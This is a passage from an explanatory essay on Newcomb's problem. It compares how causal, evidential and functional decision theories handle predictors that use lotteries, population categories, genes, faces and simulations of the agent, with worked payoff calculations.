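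Several readers also complained that Soares had to add a matching rule that is not part of the problem. He agreed that the problem is underspecified, but thought the missing details did not change what any of the theories recommends and affected their order in the table only by producing ties. In one critic's example of a tie, Omega shows an EDT agent a prime whenever the lottery draws a composite number, so the agent never sees a match, always takes one box, and earns as much as an FDT agent.

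A small extension of the calculation covers the cases in between. Let m be the chance that Omega copies a composite lottery number when it faces an EDT agent. Each copy costs the agent $999,000, the difference between $3,000,000 and $2,001,000, so FDT's lead over EDT is

m × p × $999,000.

The lead is never negative, and it is zero only if matches never happen or the lottery never draws a composite number. Soares's rule sets m to 1, which makes the lead as large as possible. In Yudkowsky's story, matches are rare. If Omega copied one composite number in a thousand, an EDT agent would lose only about $500 a round at p = 0.5. CDT's average does not depend on m, because a CDT agent takes both boxes whether or not the numbers match.

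The critic raised the opposite possibility about CDT, that Omega never shows matching numbers to people who follow it. In that case, it makes no sense to ask how well they do in this situation. This is a fair objection to comparing winnings only in rounds with a match, but it doesn't affect the averages in the table, which cover every round.

Another reader found a version in which two-boxing is right. Perhaps Omega invites the agent to play only on days when the lottery's number fits its forecast, so nobody ever sees numbers that differ. A two-boxer then plays on days with composite numbers, and a one-boxer on days with primes. Whether this helps the two-boxer depends on what the lottery does on the other days.

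| Does the lottery pay on days without an invitation? | Two-boxing, per day | One-boxing, per day | At p = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | p × $2,001,000 | (1 − p) × $1,000,000 | $1,000,500 against $500,000 |
| Yes | p × $2,001,000 | p × $2,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,000 | $1,000,500 against $1,500,000 |

If only invited players can collect from the lottery, two-boxing is better whenever p is above about one third. The agent can't influence the draw, but its policy determines which draws it can profit from. An FDT agent would therefore take both boxes too, so this habit of Omega's gives EDT no advantage over FDT. If the lottery pays every day, one-boxing is better unless p is above about 0.999. Yudkowsky specified that the lottery pays regardless of the agent's choice, which fits this case better. Armstrong's envelope differed from the program in the same way, since the envelope arrives whether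 or not Omega does, while the program gives the agent nothing unless Omega can speak.

Vanessa Kosoy asked what the matching numbers add to a visible box with a slightly unreliable Omega, where CDT and EDT also agree with each other and disagree with FDT. They add nothing as a way of separating FDT from both rivals, and the visible box is much easier to explain. But EDT takes both boxes for a different reason in each problem, and charging a fee for the small box would show this. If taking it cost $5,000, nobody who could see the million would want it, whichever theory they followed. A CDT agent who saw the two matching numbers would also leave it, but an EDT agent would pay the fee because it would still expect a $2,000,000 prize from the lottery.

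## Prediction from outward signs

A predictor can forecast a choice from a gene, questionnaire answers, or what similar people usually do, without working out how the agent will reach that choice. This requires no extraordinary abilities. Anyone who knows the predictor's method can also ask whether a different policy on the agent's part would have changed the forecast, and often it would not have.

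### Sorting people into categories

Neal describes a predictor that someone with ample money and few scruples could build today. The builder sorts people by facts such as where they were born, how tall they are and whether they have taken a philosophy course, and finds out what share of each category takes one box. Because hypothetical questions would be a poor guide to this, the builder tells a sample of people that they are facing the real problem, bribes others to vouch for the predictor's record, and watches what the sample does. If the data don't support the advertised accuracy, the builder tries again with a new sample and a lower advertised accuracy, until the predictor can achieve it.

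His worked example has two categories. Category A contains 80% of the population, and 5% of its members take one box. Category B contains the other 20%, and 55% of its members take one box. Out of 1,000 people, that gives these numbers:

| | One-boxers | Two-boxers |
|---|---|---|
| Category A | 40 | 760 |
| Category B | 110 | 90 |

If the predictor forecasts the more common choice in each category, it correctly predicts 110 of the 150 one-boxers (73%) and 760 of the 850 two-boxers (89%). Neal wants the same accuracy for both groups. If the predictor instead forecasts "one box" for everyone in B and a random 13.9% of A, it is right for about 77% of each group. This is the highest equal accuracy possible with these two categories, and it is far above the 50.05% needed for EDT and CDT to recommend different choices in the opaque problem.

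The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky staged something similar in 1992. They told 40 participants that a program from MIT had predicted their choice from their answers to earlier questions. They said that so far 92% of those who took one box had found the prize in it, against 17% of those who took both. In the experiment, 65% of participants took one box. The program did not exist, but a simple rule that Shafir and Tversky later fitted to the participants' earlier answers would have been right about 70% of the time for each group. Neal thinks this figure is probably too high, because they tested the rule on the same answers they had used to choose it.

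### What the participant knows

EDT's case for one-boxing requires that the predictor's 77% accuracy across the population also apply to the particular participant, but it need not. Suppose a participant knows that she belongs to category B and that the predictor forecasts "one box" for everyone in B. She then knows that her box is full, so the 77% figure is irrelevant to her choice.

If she knows all the percentages but not her own category, she can still rely on the 77%. She could easily not know her category if the predictor uses brain volume or a gene, though this is hard to believe if it uses height. She might instead know her category but have no idea how its members choose. For this case, Neal calculates how accurate she should expect the prediction about her to be when there are two categories and the advertised accuracy is 70%. If the categories are equally large and she is equally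 ignorant about both, the answer is still 70%. If one category contains 80% of the population, it is about 72% for members of the larger category and 63% for members of the smaller one.

Private knowledge is harder to control. A participant who thinks of an unusual argument for taking both boxes may doubt that a predictor that sorts people into categories foresaw it. Neal suggests that the predictor keep its categories secret, or make them so narrow that seemingly unusual traits are common within each one.

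He uses the same requirement to criticize a story by Viger, Hefer and Viger (2019), who favor one-boxing. In it, an oracle called Cassandra is right 99% of the time. A single parent takes one box and wins the million while a group of philosophy graduate students scoffs. Then one of the students plays, and mentions that Cassandra's only question to her was whether she was a philosophy graduate student. She takes both boxes, and the large one is empty.

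Taking the thousand is sensible for the philosophy student, though the story is meant to make her look foolish. She knows what Cassandra asked, and she has learned from her friends' scoffing how philosophy students choose. She can work out before choosing that Cassandra left the opaque box empty, so its contents are in effect visible to her. Neal tries to repair the story by making her a newcomer from military intelligence who has not heard her classmates' opinions. But if she thinks her background makes her unlike other philosophy students, she has no reason to apply the 99% figure to herself.

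What matters for EDT, then, is how much the predictor knows about the agent's choice that the agent does not. Hoang (2020), in *Purely Bayesian counterfactuals versus Newcomb’s paradox*, makes this precise for an Omega that has all the agent's data and perhaps more. Omega estimates the probability that the agent will one-box and fills the opaque box with that probability. Let q be the agent's own probability of one-boxing. With the usual prizes, one-boxing has the higher expected value, given the choice, when

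variance of Omega's estimate > 0.001 × q × (1 − q).

The variance is the agent's expected squared difference between Omega's estimate and q. If q is 50%, EDT favors one-boxing once Omega's extra data move its estimate by about 1.6 percentage points in either direction. If the data move the estimate to 80% or 20%, the box is full 68% of the time for one-boxers and 32% of the time for two-boxers. Cassandra, however, knows nothing relevant that the student doesn't, so the variance is zero and the student should take both boxes even under EDT.

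### One forecast for everybody

Neal's next predictor makes the same prediction for everyone. It estimates what most adults in Toronto would do, then fills the large box for every participant if the majority would take one box, and for no one otherwise. A trusted friend who has seen the evidence assures the participant that the share of one-boxers is either 80% or 20%, without saying which.

A participant who considers herself typical, and the two possibilities equally likely, should treat her own choice as evidence. If she takes one box, the probability that most people do is

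(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

By the same calculation, if she takes both, the box is empty with probability 0.8. Her evidence is the same as it would be with an individual predictor of 80% accuracy. Under EDT, one-boxing is worth $800,000 and two-boxing is worth $201,000.

| | 80% of Torontonians one-box | 20% of Torontonians one-box |
|---|---|---|
| Large box | full for everyone | empty for everyone |
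| One-boxers get | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Two-boxers get | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Only one column describes the real Toronto, and it applies to every participant. Two-boxers are therefore exactly $1,000 richer than one-boxers, whichever column it is. One-boxers can't taunt two-boxers for being poor, because if the one-boxers have $1,000,000, the two-boxers have $1,001,000.

EDT's figures are still correct as averages across both columns. Suppose one city has full boxes and another has empty ones, with 1,000 participants in each. The 1,000 one-boxers average $800,000 because 800 of them live in the first city, and the 1,000 two-boxers average $201,000 because 800 of them live in the second. One-boxing is correlated with living in the city with full boxes, but taking one box doesn't change where a participant lives. A survey of homeowners who have received the termite letter is similarly misleading,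 because it pools infested houses with sound ones.

Neal thinks many causes could explain why one Torontonian's choice matches the majority's, including the climate, shared genes and a book from a local shop. The participant's choice comes too late to affect any of them, so he recommends taking both boxes. He extends this argument to the category predictor, where the causes are harder to trace. He compares this case to a town settled by Norwegians and Italians, who differ in religion, diet, reading and many other ways. A predictor that uses church lists or restaurant bills might be right 80% of the time without anyone being able to say why.

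### The smoking lesion and the tickle

Neal introduces these cases with the smoking lesion, where nearly everyone finds the causal answer obvious. *Functional Decision Theory in an Evolutionary Environment* (Topper, 2020) gives a version in which smoking is again harmless, but a gene makes both smoking and cancer more likely. The gene is present in 75% of smokers and 10% of non-smokers. Cancer develops in 80% of people with the gene and 20% of those without it. Cancer lowers utility by 100 units, and smoking raises it by 5.

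Someone who smokes then has a 65% chance of cancer and an expected utility of −60, while someone who refrains has a 26% chance and an expected utility of −26. EDT therefore recommends refraining. But smoking does not give anyone the gene, and it adds 5 to their utility whether or not they have it, so CDT and FDT both recommend smoking.

Defenders of EDT usually answer with Eells's tickle defense. They argue that the craving to smoke, or "tickle", is already evidence that the agent has a higher risk of cancer. Once the agent takes the craving into account, EDT recommends smoking too.

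Neal finds this too clever. He suspects that people simply reason causally about the case and that the tickle is an afterthought. The defense also works only if the gene acts through desires the agent can notice. Suppose everybody wants to smoke, everybody knows the facts, and the gene affects which decision rule people follow. Carriers tend to follow CDT, so they smoke, while the others follow EDT and refrain. Cravings no longer distinguish the two groups, and only the final choice reveals the gene.

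The philosopher Arif Ahmed calls this version absurd, because a gene that promoted smoking would also promote it among people who had never heard of the correlation. Neal replies that we can just as easily imagine a world where everybody has heard of it. Eells objects that a gene could not change which rule a rational person follows. Neal answers that careful people have disagreed about decision theory for decades, so many of them must be making mistakes, and a gene might influence which mistakes they make.

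Only this second version resembles Newcomb's problem. Everyone in Newcomb's problem wants money and knows the rules, so one-boxers and two-boxers have to differ in how they reason. Neal still thinks a person should smoke in this version, but he admits that this is an intuition a defender of EDT might not share.

### Pollock's gene test

The philosopher John Pollock imagined a case in which a participant could look at the sign the predictor had used. The predictor reads a gene with a one-box variant and a two-box variant, and fills the opaque box only for people with the one-box variant. After the forecast, a participant can take a test that reveals their variant. Anyone who knows the result also knows what is in the box, so the test gives the same information as making the box transparent. CDT and EDT then both recommend taking both boxes, whatever the result. Pollock concluded that a participant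 should take both boxes without the test, and should certainly not pay $500 for it.

Ahmed replies that the test changes the participant's problem, because her choice is a sign of what is in the box only until she is tested. It may therefore be rational for her to take one box if untested and both if tested. The test reveals nothing new about what her choice would cause, but anyone who treats this change as irrelevant for that reason is assuming that EDT is wrong.

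In the smoking case, Neal thinks an agent that follows EDT would pay to find out whether it had the lesion and then smoke regardless of the answer, which he considers clearly irrational. In Pollock's case, whether the agent would pay depends on what it expects itself to do. Suppose the gene matches people's untested choices 80% of the time, and that asking for the test is not evidence of having either variant. An agent that is evenly unsure what it would do expects $800,000 from taking one box without the test, but only $501,000 from taking a free test and then both boxes, so it would refuse the free test. An agent would pay $500 for the test only if it was more than 99.9% sure that it would otherwise take one box, since it would then think the million almost as likely with the test as without it.

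Ahmed's reply is consistent, and Pollock's argument does not refute it. But the reply commits EDT agents to avoiding free information because of the choice they would make after learning it, just as they would pay for a blindfold on their way to a visible box.

### A sign that the policy cannot change

Suppose half the population carries the gene, and Omega fills a visible box only for carriers. On seeing a full box, 80% of carriers would leave the thousand and 80% of non-carriers would take both. Using the gene to predict what people would do on seeing a full box is therefore 80% accurate for each group. Everyone takes the thousand when the box is empty.

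There are two ways to calculate what each policy is worth. One uses the population's record, in which people who would leave the thousand find a full box 80% of the time. The other uses a single agent's 50% chance of carrying the gene, since the agent's choice of policy doesn't change whether it has the gene.

| Policy at a full box | Average in the population | Average if the gene stays the same |
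|---|---|---|
| Leave the thousand | $800,200 | $500,500 |
| Take both | $201,000 | $501,000 |

FDT uses the last column, because the gene doesn't depend on the output of the agent's decision function, and it takes both boxes. UDT as Wei Dai first described it also takes both, because it is based on the places where the world runs the agent's program, and a lab that reads a gene doesn't run that program. CDT and EDT take both as well, for their usual reason that the million is in plain view.

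The updateless version of EDT agrees with FDT about the digit of pi, but in the gene case it recommends leaving the thousand. It ignores the full box but still treats the agent's policy as evidence about the gene. People who would leave the thousand are more likely to carry the gene, so the calculation uses the middle column. Getting the gene case right therefore requires considering what the policy affects, as well as ignoring what one has seen.

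### A sign that follows the policy

Now let Omega go by the agent's face. It questions the agent beforehand about what it would do on seeing the million, and people who plan to take both boxes tend to look shifty when they deny it. Omega reads the face correctly 70% of the time. An agent that would leave the thousand expects

0.7 × $1,000,000 + 0.3 × $1,000 = $700,300,

and an agent that would take both expects

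0.3 × $1,001,000 + 0.7 × $1,000 = $301,000.

When the agent answered the question, it predicted its own choice, and its face showed that prediction. Omega did not simulate the agent or consider how it reasons. If the agent's policy had been different, it would have predicted a different choice and looked different. An FDT agent therefore leaves the $1,000, while CDT and EDT agents still take both boxes once they see that the million-dollar box is full.

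Topper does the same calculation for the traveler in the desert, with a driver who detects lies 70% of the time. A traveler who would pay on reaching the city has an expected loss of $300,700, and one who would refuse has an expected loss of $700,000. The difference is $399,300, the same as for the boxes.

Topper also tested the visible-box problem in a simulated population. Each agent followed either CDT or FDT and gave off a signal before it chose. A predictor used the signal to predict, with a known accuracy, what the agent would do on seeing both boxes full, and filled the large box accordingly. The first run had 3,000 agents, half of each kind, with prizes of 10,000 and 1,000 and an accuracy of 99%. In each of 100 generations, every agent played 100 rounds. The program then copied 1% of the agents, favoring high earners, and removed 1%, favoring low earners. It also reassigned one agent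 in a thousand to a random type.

At those settings, an FDT agent averages 9,910 a round and a CDT agent 1,100. FDT soon took over the population. Even when every agent started with CDT, the random reassignments introduced enough FDT agents that FDT had also taken over 200 generations later. Topper then drew prizes at random between 1 and 1,000,000, and accuracies between 50% and 100%. FDT quickly dominated in three of the first six runs, and the lowest accuracy among those three was 68.9%. When leaving the smaller prize doesn't raise an agent's average winnings, FDT takes both boxes as CDT does, so neither theory has an advantage.

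These results follow from the payoff formulas, so the simulation mainly illustrates them. They all depend on the assumption that the signal follows the policy, which Topper defends by pointing to poker players, nervous liars and people's ability to judge who is trustworthy. If agents instead inherited a fixed signal, an agent that switched from CDT to FDT would keep its old signal and see a full box one time in a hundred. If it left the smaller prize when the box was full, it would average 1,090 a round, compared with 1,100 for a CDT agent, and selection would slowly remove it.

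A causal theorist can accept the result of the simulation, even the way Topper ran it, by again separating the best disposition to have from the best act. Schwarz's objection that how much a theory's followers earn depends on their surroundings also applies here. MacAskill imagines a world where followers of FDT are burned at the stake, and a simulation of that world would favor CDT.

### From a physical cause to a full predictor

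In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill argues that predictors normally rely on outward signs. A predictor might know only that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. It might know how the agent has behaved before, or it might have painted the small box in a color the agent can't resist. None of these predictors runs anything like the agent's decision procedure, so FDT should treat their predictions as merely correlated with the agent's choice and recommend taking both boxes. But the appeal of one-boxing was supposed to be a main reason for adopting FDT, and that appeal never seemed to depend on the predictor's method.

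Abram Demski replied to MacAskill by distinguishing evidential Newcomb problems, in which the agent's choice is evidence about what is in the large box, from functional ones, in which the contents depend on the agent's decision procedure. The visible-box problem is functional but not evidential, because the agent can already see what is in the box. When the predictor bases its forecast on the agent's nationality, the problem is only evidential, and Demski is content for FDT to take both boxes.

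FDT's followers can no longer say that they side with one-boxers in general, because most practical ways of predicting people with modest accuracy rely on outward signs. But their argument for leaving the thousand beside a visible million was that an agent with a different policy would have found a different box, and it never relied on statistics. The argument doesn't apply to an Englishman whose box is empty because he is English, since a different policy would not have changed what he found.

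Demski adds that a group's record may depend on one member's reasoning after all. Perhaps 10% of Scots choose as they do because they grew up with the same fairy tale. If one of them had reasoned to a different choice, the rest of the 10% might have too. In Neal's Toronto, a change of that size would raise the share of one-boxers from 20% to 30%, and the boxes would still be empty. If the share had started at 45%, the same change would have filled every box in the city.

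The agent's record of past choices is another exception. If the same decision procedure made those choices in the same situation, a different output would have left a different record. FDT should take this dependence into account, as with the face rather than the gene.

MacAskill's second objection begins with a physical process, such as a lesion, that makes people inclined to one-box and also causes money to be in their box. In this case, FDT takes both boxes. He then adds an agent who inspects the lesion and puts in the money if it is the kind that inclines people to one-box. MacAskill presumes that FDT must now recommend one-boxing, since somebody is making a prediction. It seems arbitrary that adding an agent should matter so much, and it is even less clear what to do if the agent only half understands its job. Alternatively, he makes the physical process slightly more complicated at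 each step until it amounts to a predictor. At some point, a tiny physical change must switch FDT's advice.

A follower of FDT can reject the presumption about the go-between. If the lesion alone determines what the second agent does, the chooser's policy makes no more difference than before, and FDT should still take both boxes. What matters is whether the policy affects the forecast. Yudkowsky and Soares use a test from Yudkowsky's earlier work, in which a CDT agent is offered a binding commitment before the forecast. The agent would gladly bind itself to one-boxing if a predictor was about to model its reasoning, but it would refuse to bind itself to give up smoking, because that would not remove the lesion. Similarly, it would see no point in binding itself to one-boxing before a gene lab's forecast, but good reason to do so before meeting someone who reads faces.

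The second series is harder because the policy's influence has to begin somewhere, but it can begin gradually. Suppose Omega uses a questionnaire that detects, with probability s, what the agent would do on seeing a full box. Otherwise, Omega tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the visible box. An agent that would leave the thousand finds a full box with probability (1 + s)/2, and an agent that would take both finds one with probability (1 − s)/2. Leaving the thousand is the better policy when s is above 1/1,999.

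| What decides whether the visible box is full | Influence of the policy | FDT at a full box |
|---|---|---|
| A gene acting directly | none | takes both |
| A clerk who reads the gene | none | takes both |
| A questionnaire with s = 0.0004 | slight | takes both |
| A questionnaire with s = 0.0006 | slight | leaves the thousand |
| A predictor with an accurate model of the agent | strong | leaves the thousand |

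FDT's advice switches suddenly between the two questionnaires, but the two policies differ there by only about $100 one way or the other, on an average of about $501,000. Demski points out that every theory based on expected value does this, since a tiny change can decide which of two nearly equal options is better. CDT's advice can also switch when a small change alters the probability that one event causes another.

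A different kind of jump would be a serious fault in FDT. If FDT counted a process as depending on the agent's decision only once the process qualified as running the agent's algorithm, the policy's influence on it could go from none to total in a single step. Yudkowsky and Soares allow the dependence to weaken when a predictor's model is imperfect, but they don't say how far a process can fall short of being a model and still count as dependent. MacAskill calls FDT a promissory note for this reason. Demski answers that CDT also needs an account of what causes what before it can give advice.

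For genes, faces and questionnaires, researchers could supply the missing information by randomly assigning policies before the forecast, as in the imagined experiment with the digit of pi. The share of full boxes would be the same under both policies if the forecast relied on a gene, but different if it relied on the face. At the far end of MacAskill's series, where the predictor reproduces the agent's thoughts in detail, Neal changes his position and holds that even CDT recommends taking one box.

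## Prediction by simulating the agent

Neal thinks a predictor could be right 99.99% of the time only by working through the participant's actual thoughts. Sorting people into categories relies on finding others who resemble the participant, but nobody else's brain closely matches the participant's in the strength of its individual connections. A choice can also depend on whether a memory happens to surface or a pencil breaks halfway through a calculation. The predictor would therefore have to measure the participant's brain in great detail and simulate both the participant's deliberation and the room it takes place in before filling the boxes.

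Neal assumes functionalism, the view that having a mind depends on how a system works, not what it is made of. A good enough simulation of the participant is then a conscious person who remembers the participant's life and has the experience of standing in front of the boxes. A participant who knows the predictor's method must accept that they may be the simulation. If they are, the predictor has not yet filled the real boxes and will fill them based on what they choose.

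Suppose the large box is opaque and the participant thinks the two possibilities equally likely. A real participant who takes one box gives up $1,000. A simulated participant who takes one box causes the real one to gain $1,000,000. The expected effect of one-boxing is

0.5 × $1,000,000 − 0.5 × $1,000 = $499,500,

so CDT recommends it, whatever the predictor's accuracy. EDT also recommends it, by a margin of r × $999,000. With r close to 1, that is twice CDT's figure, because EDT treats the choice as a sign of what the other copy does, while CDT counts only the effects of one copy's choice.

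The online essay *Simulation-aware causal decision theory* makes the same argument. A reader objected that CDT cannot let a choice affect an earlier prediction. The author replied that Omega first scans the agent, then the simulated agent chooses, then Omega fills the boxes, and finally the real agent chooses. Each choice affects only later events, and the agent doesn't know which of the two choices it is making.

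The argument works only if the simulated agent cares about the real agent's winnings, and Neal admits that it may fail on this point. A simulated agent that cared only about itself would have nothing to gain either way, so it would choose as if it were real, and CDT would again recommend both boxes. Neal finds such indifference bizarre in someone whose thoughts nearly match the real participant's and who is never sure that they aren't that participant. He adds that people change from minute to minute, so someone who cared only about their present self would have no reason to care about their own future either. The argument would not need this defense if the participant planned to give the money to charity, since the charity benefits whichever copy is choosing.

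### Aaronson's version

Neal published the argument in *Puzzles of Anthropic Reasoning Resolved Using Full Non-indexical Conditioning* (2006), where he mentions that the journal *Mind* had rejected his paper on the idea twenty years earlier. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson reached it independently in *Dude, it's like you read my mind* (2005). Aaronson defined "you" as anything that suffices to predict your future behavior. In his example, a man at the boxes finds his mind wandering to a summer camp, a counselor and a hidden candy bar. He counts 27 letters in their names and takes one box because 27 is odd. To predict this choice, a predictor must be able to foresee everything the choice might depend on. Aaronson called predicting a person's choices "you-complete", by analogy with computing problems that are as hard as any in their class.

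Tossing a coin does not help the agent. If the agent one-boxes with probability p, and Omega fills the opaque box with the same probability, the agent expects

p × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000,

which is largest when p is 1. Aaronson repeated the argument in *The Ghost in the Quantum Turing Machine* (2013), calling it the only justification for one-boxing that makes sense to him.

### A million that may not be real

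Nozick supported two-boxing by imagining a friend who can see into the opaque box and would certainly advise taking both. Neal answered that the participant may be in a simulation that leaves the friend out. When the boxes are visible, the agent is in the friend's position, and a similar answer applies. Under Drescher's fill rule, Omega has to find out what the agent does on seeing a full box. It therefore shows the simulated agent a full box even if the real box will stay empty, so seeing the money does not prove that it is real.

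Let c be the agent's probability of being the simulation, given that it sees a full box. Assume that it cares only about the real agent's winnings, and expects the real agent to leave the thousand beside a full box and take it from beside an empty one. If the agent is the simulation, leaving the thousand gives the real agent $1,000,000 instead of $1,000, a gain of $999,000. If it is real, leaving the thousand costs $1,000. CDT therefore recommends one-boxing when

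c × $999,000 > (1 − c) × $1,000,

which means c above 1 in 1,000.

The actual probability is far higher. Suppose Omega runs one simulation and never errs. An agent that would leave the thousand sees a full box once as the simulation and once in reality, so c is 1/2. An agent that would take both sees a full box only as the simulation, so c is 1. If a CDT agent expects to take both boxes and then sees the million, it should conclude that it is being simulated and therefore has a reason to leave the thousand. So CDT recommends one-boxing when the agent sees the million, whatever the agent expected to do. An agent that sees an empty box knows it is real, because Omega never shows the simulation an empty box, so it takes the thousand. CDT therefore recommends the same policy as the conformist's, and the agent doesn't have to ignore anything it has seen.

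Bomb shows that this success depends partly on the size of the prizes. Suppose the simulated agent sees a bomb in Left and again values the real agent's life at $10 million. Taking Left saves the real agent $100 if the choice is simulated, but kills the agent if the choice is real. CDT therefore recommends Left only if c, the agent's credence that it is in the simulation, is above 0.99999. An agent that expects to take Left can have a c above that, because Omega almost never leaves it a real bomb. An agent that expects to take Right has a c of about 1/2, so CDT recommends Right. CDT can thus recommend either box, depending on which one the agent expects to take, whereas UDT takes Left.

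### The digit of pi

In Drescher's digit problem, Omega fills the box if exactly one of two things is true: the simulated agent one-boxed, or the digit is zero. If the agent is the simulation, leaving the thousand produces a full box with probability 0.9, and taking both produces one with probability 0.1. The gain from leaving it is therefore 0.8 × $999,000, or $799,200, and CDT recommends one-boxing when

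c × $799,200 > (1 − c) × $1,000,

which means c above about 1 in 800. The agent's actual c is about 0.53 if it expects to leave the thousand and 0.91 if it expects to take both.

The agent would give a billion dollars for the digit to be zero, but this does not change what CDT recommends. The simulated choice physically causes Omega's machinery to put money in a box or leave it empty, but it has no causal effect on the digit, so CDT holds the digit fixed. Unlike TDT, CDT needs no rule for which mathematical facts depend on a decision, because the simulation is an ordinary event with effects.

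EDT makes the same mistake even when the agent might be a simulation. Suppose an EDT agent expects its other copy to choose as it does. On seeing a full box, it gives a zero digit a probability of 2/11 if it takes both boxes and 1/19 if it takes one. Taking both is still evidence of a zero, though weaker evidence than when the agent knew it was real. Taking both also costs about $765,000 in expected winnings from the boxes, so the agent does it if it values a zero at more than about $5.9 million.

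### What Omega shows the simulation

Dawn Drescher (not the Gary Drescher of the fill rule) compared several other ways Omega could simulate the agent. Omega might test the agent's response to both a full box and an empty one, start with one and try the other only if the agent's choice didn't fit the first, or test only one.

| Policy | Both sights tested | Second sight only if needed | Only a full box tested | Only an empty box tested |
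|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always one box | full | full | full | full |
| Conformist | default | whichever came first | full | empty |
| Always both | empty | empty | empty | empty |
| Contrarian | default | default | empty | full |

"Default" means that the tests don't determine whether Omega fills the box, so Omega makes a fixed choice. If Omega tests how the agent responds to seeing a full box and to seeing an empty one, and fills the box by default, the contrarian does best, leaving with $1,001,000.

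With two simulations and one real agent, an agent that has not yet looked should give itself a 2/3 chance of being simulated. If it always takes one box, seeing the million lowers this chance to 1/2, because only one of the two simulations sees a full box. That is still far above 1 in 1,000, so Dawn Drescher concludes that CDT and EDT would both one-box. Her main reservation is that the agent may not be justified in assuming that it makes the same choice at every stage.

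The reservation is serious for CDT when Omega simulates the agent seeing a full box and seeing an empty one, and leaves the real box empty by default. If an agent expects to take both boxes in every case, leaving the thousand in one simulation doesn't help the real agent, because the other simulation still takes both and the real box stays empty. An agent that sees an empty box may be the real one, so it takes the thousand. It ends up with $1,000, even though always taking one box would have earned it $1,000,000. Either policy can be consistent with CDT, and the theory gives an agent with the worse policy no reason to switch to the better one.

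### Several simulations and a random choice

Neal considers a predictor that cannot copy a participant perfectly and therefore runs three simulations, each with its own random variations, and goes by the majority. The large box is opaque again. Suppose that the real participant and each simulation independently take one box with probability p. At least two of the three simulations take one box with probability

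q = 3p²(1 − p) + p³,

and the real participant expects

q × $1,000,000 + (1 − p) × $1,000.

To find the best p, set the rate of change of this sum to zero:

$6,000,000 × p(1 − p) − $1,000 = 0.

The larger solution, p = 0.999833, maximizes the expected payoff. The participant should take both boxes about once in 6,000 times, which gives an expected payoff of $1,000,000.08, eight cents more than always taking one box.

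Randomizing helps because the participant loses the million only if at least two of the three simulations take both boxes. Each has a 1 in 6,000 chance of doing so, which makes that loss extremely rare. The real participant also takes both boxes once in 6,000 times, and collects an extra $1,000 when that happens.

A participant who is deliberating gets the same answer from CDT. There is a 1/4 chance of being real, in which case one-boxing costs $1,000. There is a 3/4 chance of being one of the simulations, whose choice matters only if the other two disagree, which has probability 2p(1 − p). The expected gain from one-boxing is

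(3/4) × 2p(1 − p) × $1,000,000 − (1/4) × $1,000,

which is zero at the same p. If a participant leaned further towards one-boxing, this sum would turn negative and push them back. Neal takes the result to refute the idea that the real and simulated participants are one person who must make one choice.

The equation has a second solution, at p = 0.000167, which Neal's calculation omits. A participant who expects to one-box less often than that has almost no chance of casting the deciding vote, so under CDT they should take both boxes, and they leave with about $1,000.

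Making the box visible nearly removes this trap. If all three simulations see a full box, the best p is still about 0.9998 and the gain is still eight cents. But an agent that almost always takes both boxes would almost never find a real million, so when it sees one, it is almost certainly a simulation and has little to lose by leaving the thousand. Even a tiny chance of one-boxing is then enough for CDT to favor raising that chance. An agent is indifferent only if it is certain that every copy takes both boxes.

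### Predictors that are not literally simulations

In *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?*, Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) examine how far the argument extends. They begin with an opaque box and a predictor that is 75% accurate. Such a predictor could toss a coin, simulate the agent on tails, and fill the box at random on heads. The agent's probability of being the simulation is 1/4 under "halfing", which keeps the coin at even odds and divides the tails half equally between the two copies. It is 1/3 under "thirding", which weights each situation by the number of copies expected in it. (The names come from the Sleeping Beauty problem, where a coin decides whether someone wakes once or twice without remembering the first time.) Either probability is more than high enough for CDT to one-box.

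The choice between thirding and halfing matters when the predictor is very poor. Suppose Omega simulates the agent with probability s, showing the simulated agent a full box, and otherwise tosses a coin to decide whether to fill the visible box. As with the questionnaire, leaving the thousand is the better policy if s is above 1/1,999. For an agent that expects to leave it, CDT with thirding recommends doing so once s exceeds 1/1,997, but CDT with halfing recommends it only once s exceeds 1/999. Between 1/1,997 and 1/999, a halfer takes both boxes although leaving the thousand is the policy that earns more. This is why Cooper and colleagues build on thirding.

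They also suggest that an agent might identify with a prediction even when nobody runs a simulation. If something is certain to act as the agent does, perhaps the agent should treat it as a copy of itself. They prove that whenever the prediction varies smoothly with the agent's probability of choosing each act, the agent can have beliefs about which copy it is that make the best policy acceptable under CDT. The result also covers agents that see different things, such as a full or an empty box, if it is applied to each observation in turn. When a prediction can jump as that probability changes, they show that no reasonable beliefs of this kind will always work.

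"Let CDT approve" is weaker than it may sound. In one of their examples, a woman plays a prisoner's dilemma against a twin who must cooperate on two separate awakenings. The twin's behavior depends on hers as if the twin ran three simulations of her each time and usually followed the majority. CDT approves of three policies:

| Her chance of cooperating | Her expected utility |
|---|---|
| 0 | 2.08 |
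| about 0.36 | 1.68 |
| about 0.88 | 2.19 |

The last policy is her best, and the middle one is her worst. If both are acceptable under a theory, that theory does not determine which one she should follow.

The method also gives up something causal theorists value, since Cooper and colleagues define the best policy as EDT would, by treating the policy as evidence. They leave open how the prediction comes to match the policy. If the predictor read a gene, the same method would let a CDT agent leave the thousand, even though no choice or policy affects the gene. Requiring an actual simulation avoids this result, but then the argument covers fewer predictors.

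### Predicting without running the agent

One of Aaronson's readers objected that Omega only has to predict which boxes someone will take, and that simulating a small part of the brain might be enough. Another doubted that people can base a choice on just anything, since their computing power is limited. Aaronson replied that Omega must reproduce at least everything that might affect the choice at that moment. The first reader then imagined that Aaronson's argument had become famous. In that case, Omega could check whether a person accepted the argument, without simulating anyone, and the person would do better to take both boxes.

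The other side argues that shortcuts are impossible in principle. *Newcomb's Paradox*, from the physics research program Constructor Theory, replaces the chooser with an automaton and concludes that it should open one box because it may be the predictor's simulation. If the chooser is instead a person who creates new knowledge while deciding, nobody can have that knowledge before someone creates it. The only way to predict the choice is then to simulate the person, and the simulation itself creates the knowledge. This may be true of an original thinker, but many people choose by an argument they already know.

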